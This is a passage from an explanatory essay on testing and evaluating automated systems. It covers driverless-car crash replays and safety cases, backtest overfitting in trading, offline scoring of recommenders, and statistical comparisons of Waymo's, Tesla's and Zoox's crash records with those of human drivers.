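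Test results also depend on how other road users are scripted. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle keeps to a fixed path whatever the tested car does. Real drivers usually brake as a crash approaches. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares real crashes with the output of two earlier scenario generators and finds that the generated drivers mostly speed up into the conflict. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, makes them brake. A car could score badly against drivers who accelerate into it and still cope with real ones, so failure rates from different generators can't be compared.

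On a closed course, staff stage scenes with a real car and perhaps a dummy pedestrian on a moving platform. The brakes, tyres and sensors are real, so these trials can expose errors in the simulator. If the simulated car stops in 12.8 metres and the real one needs 15, the engineers have to correct the simulation and run the scenes again. But staff can stage only a few scenes a day, and they don't stage high-speed crashes with people in the other car. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says that neither simulation alone nor driving alone gives it enough information to judge whether a car is ready. In one of its methods that combines them, a test driver supervises the car on public roads, and whenever the driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

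### Replays of fatal crashes

Fatal crashes matter most and are the hardest to learn about from driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, cite an estimate that it would take more than 10 billion miles to show statistically that a driverless system prevents them. The researchers, all Waymo employees, therefore introduced a way to test the software in simulations of past fatal crashes. Waymo's rider-only miles up to June 2026 come to less than 3% of the 10 billion.

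Chandler, Arizona, had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. The researchers left out crashes with missing records, roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and vehicles too unlike Waymo's, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and similar records, without knowing what the work was for. In simulations, the software then replaced one driver at a time, either the *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, for instance by running a red light, or the *responder*, who had to react. It could take either role in 19 of the crashes, which brought the number of simulations to 91.

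Replacing the original driver with the Waymo car can prevent the crash through timing alone. If the original driver was 20 miles per hour over the limit, for example, the Waymo car would keep to the limit and reach the junction too late to collide. To prevent this, the researchers shifted its starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted, and started it far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range. They also stopped the other driver from braking or swerving, which generally makes the test harder than real life. They ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

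| Role of the Waymo software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across its path. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 miles per hour, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29% to 12%.

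The perfect score for initiators is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small, all of which Waymo designed its software not to do. Every crash in the set began with a human error, so the replays cannot reveal errors that only the software would make, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. They also simulated the sensors at their average performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of future crashes, 52 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.6% at the 95% confidence level.

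The responder results are more informative, because human drivers will go on running red lights in front of driverless cars. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the software didn't need to brake hard or swerve. But the comparison is biased against human drivers, because the set includes only crashes that the people involved failed to avoid. The human score is therefore zero, and the many similar situations that human drivers escaped are missing.

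*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, dealt with part of this problem. It reran the 16 conflicts in which the Waymo car had needed urgent action, replacing the Waymo software with the reference model of an attentive human. The software avoided 12 of the crashes and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while the model avoided 10 and removed 84%. The difference of only two crashes suggests that a sober driver who was watching the road and approached as the Waymo car did would also have much of the software's advantage over the original drivers.

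Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has since run its own replays. In *Preventing fatal collisions*, Beuse (2023) examines fatal truck crashes between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. He says that Aurora's software would have prevented all 29 in which it could have replaced the initiator, but gives no figure for responders. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) covers 14 crashes on a Californian motorway and includes both roles, but concludes only that the software would not have caused any of the deaths. That would be true even if the truck had failed to avoid a crash caused by someone else. Aurora also altered some of the scenes, in one case to make it harder, and warns that details may differ from the original collisions. These replays are useful engineering exercises but much weaker evidence than the Arizona study, which reports its exclusions and every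 outcome.

### Safety cases

Many developers use a safety case to decide whether these results are good enough. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Acceptably safe here means without unreasonable risk, so some risk remains. The oil, rail and nuclear industries used safety cases before the car industry did. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), international regulation requires such an argument before an automated vehicle can receive type approval.

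Aurora has published the upper levels of its argument. The top claim is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five claims: the vehicle is safe in normal driving (G1), it is safe when something fails (G2), the company finds and corrects safety problems (G3), the vehicle is safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events (G4), and the company is trustworthy (G5). Staff keep dividing each claim until they can support each part directly. Aurora (2022) counts about 200 claims for trucks with an operator on board and almost 500 for trucks without one. The larger set omits claims about operator training and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to safety after a fault.

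One branch from Beuse and Lieu's paper runs like this:

1. The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
2. One reason is that the company is trustworthy (G5).
3. Four levels further down, one reason for that is that staff continually review industry standards and best practices and document how far the company follows them (G5.1.1.1.3).
4. The evidence might be a procedure for finding new standards, a library of those found, and records of how Aurora conforms to each.

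Beuse and Lieu also expect evidence under G1 that links each standard to a requirement for the vehicle. If a standard said that a truck must detect a tyre on the road from a certain distance, an inspector could start from the library, find the requirement that Aurora's engineers derived from that standard, and look for the test results.

The branch is easy to follow, and Aurora makes one person responsible for getting the evidence for each claim, which helps with accountability. But Aurora deliberately names no standards in its claim about them. Beuse and Lieu explain that this lets the company drop an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. The claim could also be true of a company that reviewed every standard, followed few of them and carefully documented why. An inspector who finds the paperwork in order learns something about the company's habits, but still has to check whether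 the truck can detect the tyre.

Durán and Formanek could not say where the chain of evidence for a testing method ends. At Aurora it ends with a Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives, who can approve or reject a safety case. Aurora announced that it began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, after closing its safety case for driverless operation. The executives have a commercial interest in launching, though they also have much to lose from a fatal crash. In early 2026 Aurora hired a firm called Edge Case to review the structure and claims of the safety case. Such a review is better suited to finding a missing claim than a bad test result. Beuse and Lieu oppose making safety cases compulsory because they fear that companies would treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Their fear is reasonable, but under a voluntary system the company chooses both what to claim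 and who checks it.

### Backtests

A trading firm can test a strategy on recorded past prices. In a backtest, a researcher gives the program the data up to some past morning, notes the order it would have sent, fills that order at the price of the time, subtracts trading costs, and moves on to the next day. She has to keep later information out, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if she tests only shares that still trade today, she leaves out the companies that have since gone bankrupt.

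Researchers usually summarise the result with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and scaled to a year. With 252 trading days in a year, a strategy that earns an average of 0.05% a day above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 0.8%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of (0.05/0.8) × √252, or about 1.

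The trouble starts when the researcher tries many strategies and keeps the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how good the best of several worthless strategies will look. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over *y* years varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. If the researcher tries *N* independent strategies of this kind, the expected value of the highest measured ratio is approximately

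(1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 45 strategies the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket comes to 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5 for five years of data gives 1.00. The best of 45 worthless strategies can therefore be expected to look as good as the strategy in the previous paragraph.

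When someone tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio averages 1, but it reaches 1 in only about 44% of such searches. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. Their warning about trying many strategies still holds, because a single worthless strategy would reach 1 only about once in 80 attempts.

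In another example, which looks like ordinary research, they generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. By a standard test, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1%, even though the random prices contained no pattern to find. For 8,800 independent strategies, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9. The lower result makes sense because many of the rules were nearly the same. Buying on the 11th day and holding for four days, for example, is much like holding for five. A ratio of 1.27 is about what the formula gives for 100 independent strategies.

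A firm can correct for this by comparing the winner's score with the best score that luck would produce from the same number of trials. If it has tried 1,000 independent strategies on five years of data, luck would produce a best score of about 1.46, so a winner that scores 1.2 is no evidence of skill. The firm can also use more data. It would need 10.6 years of prices to bring the expected best score from 1,000 worthless strategies down to 1. Both calculations require the number of trials, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. Keeping some data back for a final check doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher whose strategy fails the check can change it and try again, which makes the reserved data part of the search.

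Bailey and colleagues show that an investor who chooses a strategy because of a lucky backtest can do worse than average afterwards. In simulations where a run of gains tended to reverse, the strategies that performed best in the first half performed worst in the second. The simulations don't show how often real markets behave this way, but they say that most hedge funds' results show the kind of dependence between periods that produces the effect.

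Even when every trial is counted honestly, a backtest leaves out the market's reaction to the strategy. The historical prices stay the same however much the program buys in the simulation. The program in the first section had an expected gain of four pence a share and a cost of one. If its real orders raise the average purchase price by three pence, they wipe out the profit, and the backtest won't show it. The other driver in the Arizona crash replays never reacts either, but that mostly makes the software look worse, whereas a backtest usually makes the strategy look better. Firms can estimate the effect of their orders or begin with small ones. EU law also requires them to test that an algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading, which has little to do with whether it makes money.

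### Scoring a recommender on old logs

An online shop also has past records, but they cover only how customers responded to products that the old recommender displayed. If the shop scores a new recommender by how often it picks products that people bought, it rewards the new program for imitating the old one.

A common correction is *inverse propensity scoring*. For each visit, the shop needs a record of the item shown, the reward (such as 1 for a sale and 0 for none), and the probability with which the old program chose that item. The estimated reward per visit under the new program is

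(1/*n*) × Σ *reward* × (*new probability* / *old probability*)

where *n* is the number of visits and the sum runs over all of them. A sale counts for more if the new program would show that item more often than the old one did.

Suppose that over 1,000 visits the old program showed shoe A 80% of the time and shoe B 20% of the time, choosing at random. A sold 40 pairs in 800 visits and B sold 20 in 200, so the shop made 60 sales. The new program would show A 30% of the time and B 70%. Each sale of A therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each sale of B a weight of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The estimate for the new program is 40 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5 = 85 sales per 1,000 visits, 25 more than the old program made. The shop can calculate this before any customer sees the new program.

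The method is least reliable where the two programs differ most. If the old program had shown B on only 1% of visits, only ten visits would provide data on it, and each sale of B would carry a weight of 70. With a true sales rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten visitors buys B, which would make its estimated sales zero. One purchase adds 70 sales to the estimate and two add 140. Shops can cap the weights to reduce these swings, but then they underestimate B's sales. If the old program never showed B, the formula cannot estimate its sales at all. This is a serious limitation because many rankings always put the highest-scoring product first, and a page of twenty products has so many possible arrangements that the logs contain almost none of them.

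Published comparisons of offline scores with live results are mixed, mostly for understandable reasons. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2011), Li, Chu and colleagues used logs from Yahoo's front page, where some visitors had seen articles picked at random. Their offline scores agreed well with live results. In *Offline and Online Evaluation of News Recommender Systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014), Garcin, Faltings and colleagues found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on past data but the worst with live readers, probably because readers were going to find those stories anyway. The most relevant work for shopping is *Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), by Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo. They found the usual corrections unsatisfactory for personalised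 product recommendations and proposed a new one, which they checked against live experiments. Offline scores are therefore good for rejecting poor programs without a live test, and they deserve more confidence if the old program chose partly at random.

The shop also decides whether the reward is sales or profit. Neither measures whether the customer would have been happier with a different pair of shoes, so a high offline score is not evidence that the system is designed to serve the customer's interests.

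### Cases nobody foresaw

Engineers can script a scene only after someone has thought of it or a car has encountered it. Varying the scene helps less than one might expect from the number of variations, because they are all based on the same event. Aurora, for example, runs thousands of variations on a single crash, with different speeds and positions. Waymo's staff review simulated collisions derived from test drivers' takeovers and check whether its set of scenarios already covers that kind of event. This can reveal gaps, but only in situations that the test cars encountered.

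Using the software can also create new situations. Scanlon and colleagues point out that people may misread a driverless car's intentions or drive differently around it, and records of human crashes don't include such cases. Similarly, past prices don't show how rival traders will respond to a new strategy, and a shop's logs don't show how customers will respond to a new product.

Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to work out roughly how likely the next event is to be of a kind not yet seen. If a company has recorded 10,000 conflicts on the road and sorted them into kinds, and 50 of the kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next conflict will be of a new kind is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. A fleet with 400 conflicts a day would meet about two new kinds every day. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous they will be, and it holds only while the roads and the software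 stay the same. Developers can limit the damage by starting small, with an operator on board, a low cap on orders or a live trial on a few customers, although this still makes the people in and around the first cars part of the test.

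## Crash records of driverless cars

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. If the cars have driven far enough, this is better evidence of performance than a simulation, because the cars meet pedestrians and drivers whose behavior no engineer scripted. Serious crashes are rare, so gathering enough data can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

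### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance *F* of a death in every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*). If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be surprising for such a dangerous fleet, so an observer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F*. Setting e^(−*Fn*) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives

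miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Those roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, a fleet would need to drive 3.0/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

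Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are within 2% of that distance, but the formula requires a record without deaths, and the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. One was a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In Arizona a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo, and in August 2026 a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas. Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of them, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these too.

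The San Francisco and Arizona crashes happened before Waymo's count ended in June 2026. Allowing for two deaths raises the 3.0 in the formula to 6.3 and the required distance to 578 million miles. At the national rate, a fleet would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so a total of two is weak evidence of either a higher or a lower death rate. The Dallas crash happened after the count ended, and allowing for a third death raises the required distance to about 711 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't publish one.

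The national rate is also a rough benchmark. It includes motorcycles, country roads and motorways, and it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. By its figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, counting crashes would lower the human rate by 8% and raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

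It takes much more driving to show that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The problem is easy to see for a fleet that is 80% safer, because one of RAND's formulas gives 78 million miles, although even a perfect fleet needs 275 million.

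By an exact calculation, a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 93% chance of driving 711 million miles with no more than three deaths, and so of passing the test. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around September 2028, but it would pass only if it got there without a fourth death.

All these calculations assume that the risk per mile stays the same, although a new city or a software update can change it. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the engineer Phil Koopman, who calls the RAND report dated and points to later work on the limits of such calculations.

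### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo can already compare its injury record with that of human drivers. Its safety page covers surface streets in five areas up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentage differences and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
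|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo builds its benchmark. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide, both cars and their miles count toward the human totals. A collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one car to Waymo's total, so dividing human crashes by miles would be unfair to Waymo. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

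Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their average is three. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is five. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles then has a crash rate 80% below the benchmark, rather than 67% below the unadjusted average. The adjustment is reasonable because robotaxis go where customers are. But it doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

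For the any-injury comparison, Waymo also corrects for crashes not reported to the police. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, against 0.67 for Waymo, which is 82% lower. The estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

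The serious-injury comparison is more uncertain because it rests on only three Waymo crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the true average over that many miles is 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. That is 1% to 15% of the 58 expected crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would probably be at least 70%.

The interval allows for chance but not for missing data. Waymo counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. Reports are presumably most likely to be missing for the newest crashes. Waymo's earlier edition, online in March 2026, gave a reduction of 92%, which implies three crashes when about 38 were expected. The improvement to 95% therefore comes from further driving in which Waymo confirmed no serious injuries.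 If three of the unknown cases proved serious, the reduction would be 90%.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used similar methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They sorted the crashes into 11 types, and Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction is also 96% in the newer data, which cover nearly five times as many miles.

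Waymo did less well in rear-end collisions, which make up almost half of its injury crashes in the newer data. It had 88, which is 48% fewer than the 169 expected. A car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind, however well it follows traffic rules.

Some of the reduction in injuries could be because robotaxis carry fewer people who could be hurt, since they have no driver and are empty between rides. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction.

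### An independent count

Staff of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had to send to the federal road-safety agency from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes, including some with a human supervisor in the car.

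Many of these were scrapes that a human driver would never have reported. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They said yes if an airbag had deployed, but usually no if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. They found 159 such crashes. Waymo had 89 of them, including 64 in which its car had no human driver.

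Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. For human drivers in the same areas and years, Collision Repair Mag gives 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction would be between 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds to the uncertainty, but if they had wrongly rejected 20 Waymo crashes, including those would still leave a reduction of 59%.

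The results for individual cities look quite different from Waymo's:

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The small sample explains the IIHS's result for Austin. It covered only about 555,000 Waymo miles, in which human drivers would have had two or three crashes, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. Waymo's newer figure comes from 21 million miles.

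The San Francisco result is harder to interpret. The IIHS included crashes with only property damage, and Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the small reduction there. For example, if human drivers there had 10 reportable crashes per million miles and Waymo had 3.25, Waymo's true rate would be 67.5% lower. But if police records contained only half of the human crashes and the researchers found all of Waymo's, the recorded rates would be 5 and 3.25, and Waymo's would appear only 35% lower.

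Waymo's method also raises its San Francisco benchmark by giving more weight to the streets where its cars drive most and by adding unreported injuries. That benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix benchmark. Waymo may also have improved since 2024. It isn't clear how much each of these factors contributes, so the 90% and the 35% are both somewhat uncertain.

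The two comparisons give nearly the same result for injury crashes. The IIHS found 81% fewer across all four cities, and Waymo claims 82% fewer in its five areas. The comparisons seem to differ mostly on minor crashes, which are the most poorly recorded for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues also looked at whether driverless cars avoid hitting others but brake so abruptly that others hit them. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. So the cars' braking does not seem to put the drivers behind them at greater risk. The study is a preprint and has not yet been through a journal's peer review.

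### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party claims, and Waymo summarises both. The earlier one, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would probably have had only a handful of injury claims over that distance, so the absence of any was encouraging but weak evidence.

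A later study covered 25 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Because newer cars have better safety equipment, the study also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, which makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage comes mainly from having newer cars.

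Claims depend partly on who was to blame, unlike counts of all crashes. If another driver hits a Waymo from behind, the crash is counted but probably doesn't lead to a claim against Waymo. The results fit the IIHS finding that driverless cars were seldom the main cause of their crashes. Swiss Re supplied its own data on claims involving human drivers but did the studies jointly with Waymo, so they are less independent than the IIHS count.

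### Tesla, Zoox and missing miles

This evidence covers only Waymo's robotaxis. The IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because American companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the study, which would be a good record if its cars had driven fifty million miles but a bad one if they had driven five million.

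Amazon's Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026 by the time of the Los Angeles Times review. That number can't be converted into a crash rate without knowing how many miles its cars drove. It also includes minor collisions, so it isn't comparable to the figures for human drivers, which come from police records.

Only rough figures are available for Tesla's mileage. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in Austin between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. It compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. On those figures, Tesla's cars crashed nine times as often, even though each carried a safety monitor who could step in.

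The comparison mixes two kinds of crash, because Tesla's nine include some that a person might not have reported, such as a collision with an animal and a bump while reversing. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the companies' crashes were serious enough to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, two of its nine crashes would be that serious, or four per million miles, which is about the same as the human rate in the study.

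But the 22% comes from a period when companies had to report even trivial scrapes. The rules changed in June 2025, just before Tesla's count began, so more than two of the nine crashes may qualify. Reading the crash descriptions could settle this, but Tesla has redacted much of them. The record is even less informative because nobody can tell how many crashes the monitors prevented. Nine crashes under these conditions don't justify the headline or any confidence in Tesla's cars.

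Tesla's limited hours also make its crash record hard to compare with others. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tesla recently moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the company was still working on detecting pets in the dark. The service therefore misses the late-night hours, when human drivers crash most often per mile.

### The choice of human benchmark

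The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A passenger might reasonably ask whether a Waymo drives better than a sober friend who pays attention. Waymo uses an attentive driver as the benchmark in its simulations, but it says it can't make the same comparison with crash records because nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive.

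A rough calculation shows how much the choice of benchmark could matter. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If those shares also apply to serious injuries and never overlap, removing all these crashes from the benchmark, but keeping the miles those drivers covered, cuts the expected number from 58 to 27. Waymo's three crashes would then be an 89% reduction, with a confidence interval that starts at about 67%, so drunk drivers alone don't explain Waymo's advantage. Police probably miss a good deal of distraction, though, so a truly attentive driver would crash less often than this benchmark implies.

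For a pedestrian, the right comparison is with the average driver, because that is roughly who would be driving in the robotaxi's place. A passenger needs a comparison with the taxi or ride-hailing driver she would otherwise have hired, but Waymo says there are no public crash and mileage data for these drivers that would allow one.

Passengers also care about the risk per trip, but the published rates are per mile and include miles driven without a passenger. If a third of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would rise to about 1.0 per million miles with a passenger, still 73% below the human benchmark. Taxis with human drivers also drive empty miles, so a proper comparison would have to include those.

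### New cities, freeways and software updates

Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of Waymo's rider-only miles. None of the five areas gets much snow, and both Waymo and the IIHS leave freeways out of their comparisons. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record is therefore strong evidence about driving across Phoenix on a dry day, but much weaker evidence about driving on a freeway in winter, where speeds are higher and the car may take longer to stop.

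According to the required-miles formula, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars in a new city have a lower injury-crash rate than Waymo's average human benchmark. The same test for serious injuries needs about 14 million miles. A city could therefore learn quite early whether injuries are unusually common, but would have to wait much longer to learn about serious ones.

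Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about two in the same 8.6 million miles, and there is a 15% chance that they would have none. The 87% reduction in all injury crashes is far better evidence, since Waymo's cars had about seven when 56 were expected.

Waymo pools the crash data from all its software versions because splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown, but a new fault could still go unnoticed in the total. In early 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means two or three a week. If a faulty update doubled the rate for one week, there would be about five. About one ordinary week in eight has five or more, so the extra crashes would be hard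 to notice at first and would hardly change the long-run average.

Some faults don't appear in crash rates. A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus endangers children, but the violation doesn't affect its crash rate unless it hits someone. Waymo recalled its software over this kind of fault. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records treat human drivers the same way. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash isn't counted.

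Reported crash rates can also change because the reporting rules change. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be real, but the 2025 amendment raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable. Waymo (2025) describes in its September release notes how it adapted its figures to the new rules. The change affects the injury and airbag comparisons less, because companies still have to report those crashes.

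### How far to trust a company's own figures

Waymo's employees chose the outcomes, built the benchmark and did the analysis. In January 2025, Waymo began reading the crash descriptions for injuries of unknown severity, which could only add crashes to its total (Waymo, 2025). In the same update it introduced the adjustment for location, which generally helps a fleet that drives in busy districts. Both changes to the method make sense, but a company that can choose among sensible methods may be slower to adopt the ones that make it look worse.

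Other researchers can repeat much of Waymo's work because the company publishes its benchmark data and the identification numbers of the crash reports it used. The IIHS reached almost the same result for injuries with a different method. Outsiders still have to trust Waymo that the mileage is correct and the crash reports are complete. The IIHS used the same mileage and reports, so its study wouldn't reveal an error in either.

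Such an error would have to be very large to change the main finding. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. Sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. But Waymo's true rate would match the human rate only if it had concealed more than 800 injury crashes, many of them known to another driver, a hospital or the police. Concealing a few serious crashes would be easier, and would affect the serious-crash rate more because only three are on record.

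Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand won't be practical as fleets grow. They want better national data on crashes and mileage, which would also allow comparisons with Tesla and Zoox. Until then, the strong evidence covers only one company's cars, on city streets in a few places. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best of the technology has fewer collisions than human drivers but that nobody can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

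## Market data on algorithmic trading

Researchers can judge robotaxis by crashes per mile because nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but trading has no such measure. If a program buys a share at £10.00 and sells it a minute later at £10.04, its firm gains four pence, but whoever sold at £10.00 has missed the same four pence. The program may have found a mistake in the price, or it may only have been quicker than somebody else. A losing trade doesn't show that the program made an error, since even a good strategy loses on many of its trades.

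For a pension fund that uses an execution algorithm, the closest measure to a driverless car's crash rate is implementation shortfall, the cost of delay and of the effect of the fund's own orders on the price. If the price was £10.00 when the fund decided to buy a million shares, and it paid £10.02 on average, the shortfall was £20,000. A fund can use this measure to compare brokers. But funds and brokers mostly keep the figures to themselves, and the figures don't include the effect on everyone else in the market.

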